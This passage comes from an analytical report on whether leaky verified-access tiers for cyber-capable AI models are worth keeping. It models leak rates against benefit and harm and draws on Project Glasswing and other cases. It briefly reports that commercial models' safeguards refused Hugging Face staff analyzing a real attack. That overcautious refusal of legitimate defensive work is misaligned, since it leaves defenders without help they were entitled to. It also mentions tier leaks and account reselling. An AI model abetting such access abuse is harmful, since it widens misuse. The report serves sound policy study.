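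The 80% fall covers only the copies that Fortra and its partners could see. Fortra doesn't give the starting or final count, or explain how it searched. A criminal who hid a server better or switched to a different tool would have lowered the count as much as one who gave up. Fortra says criminals now abuse the tool far less often, but it gives no figure for attacks. The takedown times start when the partners detected a copy, so they leave out the time it had already been running. Fortra also has an interest in showing that its product is under control. Still, a fall that large probably reflects a real drop in use, since the partners were removing hundreds of servers and domains.

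About a fifth of the visible copies remained, as did 97 of the addresses in the police operation. Criminals still had the program files and could install them on new servers, so the partners had to continue the work. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* had predicted at the launch that this would take persistence.

The same kind of campaign might work against a reusable attack tool written by an AI model if the tool needs a server that stays in contact with its victims. But copies of one commercial product behave in similar ways, which made them easier for the partners to recognize. An exploit may run only once, and a model can write a different version for each user, so investigators may have nothing to search for.

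### Repairing the damage from released outputs

Patching is the most effective remedy for a leaked exploit, because a patched computer is protected from every copy of that exploit, however many people have it. A provider that has kept the outputs from a stolen account can tell software makers which of their flaws an outsider now knows about. If the customer had zero data retention, the provider has no outputs to check, and the customer may not know what the thief asked for.

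The software maker then has to move the flaw up a long queue. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2026. The usual 90 days for a fix is reasonable when only an honest researcher knows about a flaw, but it is much too long once a thief also knows. Even after a patch is released, users who haven't installed it remain vulnerable.

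Warning likely targets helps most before a patch exists. If the thief asked about software for booking hospital appointments, the provider could use a group like Health-ISAC to alert hospitals, which could then take the system off the internet or watch it more closely. An exploit against a popular browser puts nearly everyone at risk, so the provider has no short list of targets to warn. Detailed warnings can also leak, and Microsoft suspected this had happened with the advance notices it gave security companies.

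Prosecution can stop a person from using the copies they have, and it may deter others, but it is slow. Peter Williams began selling Trenchant's tools in 2022 and didn't go to prison until 2026. Imprisoning him also couldn't delete the copies his buyer had. In its lawsuit over Storm-2139, Microsoft identified several people who appeared to live outside the United States, where American courts have less power over them.

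None of these remedies works for general knowledge. Suppose the model taught an outsider how a common type of programming error lets an attacker take control of a computer. Developers can patch each program once someone finds the error in it, but the outsider can still look for it in other programs. There is no particular company to warn, and understanding the error isn't normally a crime. A model trained on exempt answers presents the same problem on a larger scale, since patching every flaw mentioned in its training data wouldn't remove its ability to find others.

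## Is a verified-access tier that leaks still worth having?

A provider that gives up on a leaking tier has to either block everyone from the abilities it unlocks for verified users or open them to everyone. A leaking tier is worth having if it does better than both of these options.

### Comparing the three choices

A simple comparison needs four numbers:

- B is the benefit to verified users.
- L is the benefit that other legitimate users would get if they had access too.
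- H is the harm that would follow if everyone had access.
- e is the share of that harm that leaks let through.

Blocking everyone brings neither benefit nor harm, so its value is 0. The tier is worth B − eH, and opening access to everyone is worth B + L − H. The tier is therefore better than blocking everyone when B is greater than eH, and better than opening access to everyone when (1 − e)H is greater than L.

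With B = 10, L = 5 and H = 100, the tier is better than blocking access if e is below 10%, and better than opening it to everyone if e is below 95%.

| Share of harm that leaks through (e) | Block | Tier | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 8 | −85 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −85 |
| 96% | 0 | −86 | −85 |

At 20%, the tier is far better than opening access to everyone, but a block is better still. Keeping most people out is a weak defense of a leaky tier when the possible harm is this large.

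The share of harm that gets through can be very different from the share of accounts that leak. Suppose 20 equally harmful skilled groups would cause 80 of 100 units of harm, and thousands of amateurs would cause the other 20. If the check stops every amateur but only half of the groups, it keeps out nearly everyone who meant harm, but the remaining 10 groups still cause 40 units, so e is 40%.

The tolerable leak also depends on how bad the harm could get. Here B and L stay at 10 and 5:

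| H | Tier beats a block if e is below | Tier beats opening if e is below | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any value | Never | Open |
| 12 | 83% | 58% | Tier below 58%, otherwise open |
| 100 | 10% | 95% | Tier below 10%, otherwise block |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.5% | Tier below 1%, otherwise block |

The limit in the second column is B divided by H, so if the harm is ten times greater, the limit is a tenth as high, unless the benefit grows too. A provider would also struggle to show that its leak rate was below a 1% limit, since nobody has measured a leak rate for these tiers.

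### Harm that attackers could cause anyway

H should count only harm that attackers couldn't cause with other tools, because blocking the model doesn't prevent the rest. If attackers could do 70 of the 100 units of damage with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, H is 30. The tier then beats a block as long as the leak is no more than 33%. Other tools also strengthen the case for opening the model. If attackers could do 97 of the 100 units without it, H is 3, which is less than L, and opening the model beats even a tier that never leaks.

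Open-weight substitutes are getting closer to closed models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in the institute's 2025 tests. For any one model, H should therefore shrink within months, though attackers who want the newest abilities still gain from a leak.

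That gain was probably substantial in spring 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports a US government test of exploit writing in which Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and Anthropic's best public model scored 38.1.

The same rule applies to B, because verified users have substitutes too. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The site's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff finished the work on their own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. A verified tier would have been worth only the time and quality they lost by switching.

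A provider can also keep a tier for a while and then open the model. Commey models this as a head start for selected defenders, which works only if they deploy their protection before attackers get the same capability and before the public release. Let defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and attackers obtain an equivalent at a rate of λ, with a head start of τ years. The chance of success is then

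μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In the paper's baseline, μ is 2.5, λ is 0.95 and the best head start is 1.72 years, which gives about a 72% chance. If leaks doubled the attackers' rate, the chance would fall to about 57%. These rates are illustrative assumptions, but the formula shows that a leak can shorten a head start without making it worthless.

### What verified defenders gain

The best evidence on B comes from Project Glasswing. Mosk compared public records of software flaws at 13 large US firms in the program with those at Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

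Attackers don't seem to have exploited the extra disclosures. The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so growth in the total number of flaws could explain much of that fall. The study is better evidence that disclosure did no harm than that attacks became rarer.

The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because Anthropic chose those firms for the importance of their software and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. It also can't show whether users installed the fixes. Still, Glasswing produced these gains after reportedly leaking to a Discord group on its first day. The leak seems to have done little harm, partly because of who got in, so Glasswing is an example of a leaking tier that was worth having.

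The US government cut off Mythos 5 for two weeks in June 2026, which was close to a block. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter suggests that defenders value access highly, but it doesn't measure what they lost.

### Does the check stop the people who matter?

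OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) rejects both unrestricted release and confining strong cyber models to a few organizations. It argues that criminals will use whatever tools are available, so trusted defenders need better tools quickly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also favors a middle course, arguing that a closed model reduces misuse but that its benefits to defenders are narrow and depend on whom the vendor privately chooses.

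Wybitul argues that verification can help honest users and leaves none of them worse off if providers require it only for requests they would otherwise refuse, since users can ignore the offer. Wybitul also argues that attackers would have to obtain a legitimate credential, which is harder than rewording a prompt. The argument about honest users is sound as long as providers don't start refusing more requests to push people into verification. The argument about attackers depends on e, which Wybitul doesn't estimate.

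The opposing argument is that determined attackers get in while honest users bear the burden. Commey points out that a state agency or an organized criminal group may be able to steal a model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. A small organization defending itself often can't do any of these. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives attackers better access than defenders.

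More than 400 scientists have made a similar complaint about online age checks. They signed an open letter arguing that the checks are easy to bypass and threaten privacy, according to PC Gamer's *Scientists warn against crappy age verification*. The comparison is only partly fair, because someone who gets past an age check may face no further scrutiny, whereas an AI provider can monitor what an approved account does.

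The argument about determined attackers doesn't cover the many attackers who are neither rich nor skilled. In Commey's model, which assumes that controlled access leaves 4% of opportunistic misuse in place, permanent control was the best of four policies in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The share was 2.5% in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, but the direction makes sense, because a tier is most useful against people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but won't go to much trouble for it.

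A tier also lets the provider keep control after release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, concede that tiers don't eliminate misuse, but argue that they preserve the provider's ability to monitor users, limit them and revoke their access. A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up all three. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) acknowledges that a gatekeeper may deny access unfairly. Open weights remove the gatekeeper, but they also make the model available to anyone who wants to use it for attacks.

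Armin Ronacher, a programmer, objects that Anthropic has a financial incentive to restrict its strongest models and presents those restrictions as safety measures, although some may be defensible. His objection is a good reason to want outsiders to check a provider's estimates of H and e, but it isn't evidence that either number is small.

### Keeping the worst abilities closed

Some researchers would use tiers for most dangerous abilities but withhold the worst from nearly everyone. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) divides biology questions into three sets. Models should answer harmless questions from anyone, and questions about research with some potential for misuse from verified scientists. The third set is a narrow group of questions whose answers could contribute to a catastrophe, and models should refuse to answer these for general users. Even biosecurity specialists would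 need additional vetting to get answers, and only for testing what a model can still do.

Toh and Jain go further and propose a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access regime.

Leakage alone is a reason to separate the worst abilities from the rest. Suppose ordinary exploit work has a benefit of 9 and a possible harm of 50, while a few catastrophic abilities have a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 950. If leaks cause 2% of each possible harm, a tier that covers both is worth 10 − 20, or −10, and blocking both would be better. A tier that covers only the ordinary work gives up a tenth of the benefit but is worth 9 − 1, or 8.

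Anthropic's program already does some of this. Cycode, a security company that joined it, lists developing ransomware among the uses that stay blocked for members.

This also shuts out honest specialists, such as a vaccine researcher who needs an answer from the closed set. The example includes that loss as the lost benefit of 1, but a larger benefit could change the result. The block also has to hold for approved users, and Helton found that it didn't always.

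### What honest users pay

Checks reject some people they should accept. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher says they passed the identity check but were still told that their account was ineligible or their identity unverified. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. A coworker got into OpenAI's program after several tries on different devices, but OpenAI's support staff replied that the program allowed no retries or appeals. This is one applicant's account, so it doesn't show how common such rejections are.

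A stricter check can remove more benefit than harm. Suppose it cuts e from 8% to 4% but also turns away users who account for 3 of the 10 units of benefit. With H at 100, the tier's value rises from 2 to 3. With H at 30, it falls from 7.6 to 5.8, so the provider would do better to keep the original check.

Independent researchers were put at a disadvantage when large firms got Mythos Preview and they didn't. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. They stayed active and reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, so they were harmed, but less than you would think from the 57% drop alone. Anthropic has since let individuals apply for its lowest tier.

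Small hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to use a cyber model. OpenAI plans to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes putting the model into a security product and announces a $35 million fund for open-source software. Working through intermediaries can recover some of L without giving every hospital an exemption that could leak. But in Lawfare, the researchers who coined the term "differential access" argue that neither company has a concrete strategy for the organizations that need help most.

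Access also differs between countries. Most governments and central banks were not among the first organizations with access to Mythos Preview, according to Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which summarizes reporting by Rest of World. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defense, and that a foreign provider or government can take it away.

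Leaks make this inequality worse. A criminal in an excluded country can rent an account from a reseller and accept the risk that the reseller reads everything, but a hospital there can't responsibly send details of its unpatched systems through the same service.

Verified users also give up some privacy, as Wybitul concedes, because the system connects real names to requests. In late October 2026, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some members feared they would be training their own competitors, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Such monitoring may reduce e, but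 it also reduces B if careful users leave.

The identity documents are another target. This Week in Security's *Papers, please* warns that age-check laws create "vast banks of personal information". In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor may have exposed ID photos that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. No similar theft from a verified AI tier appears to have been made public. These tiers collect documents from far fewer people, but some are security testers, whose identities would be especially useful to an impostor applying for an exemption.
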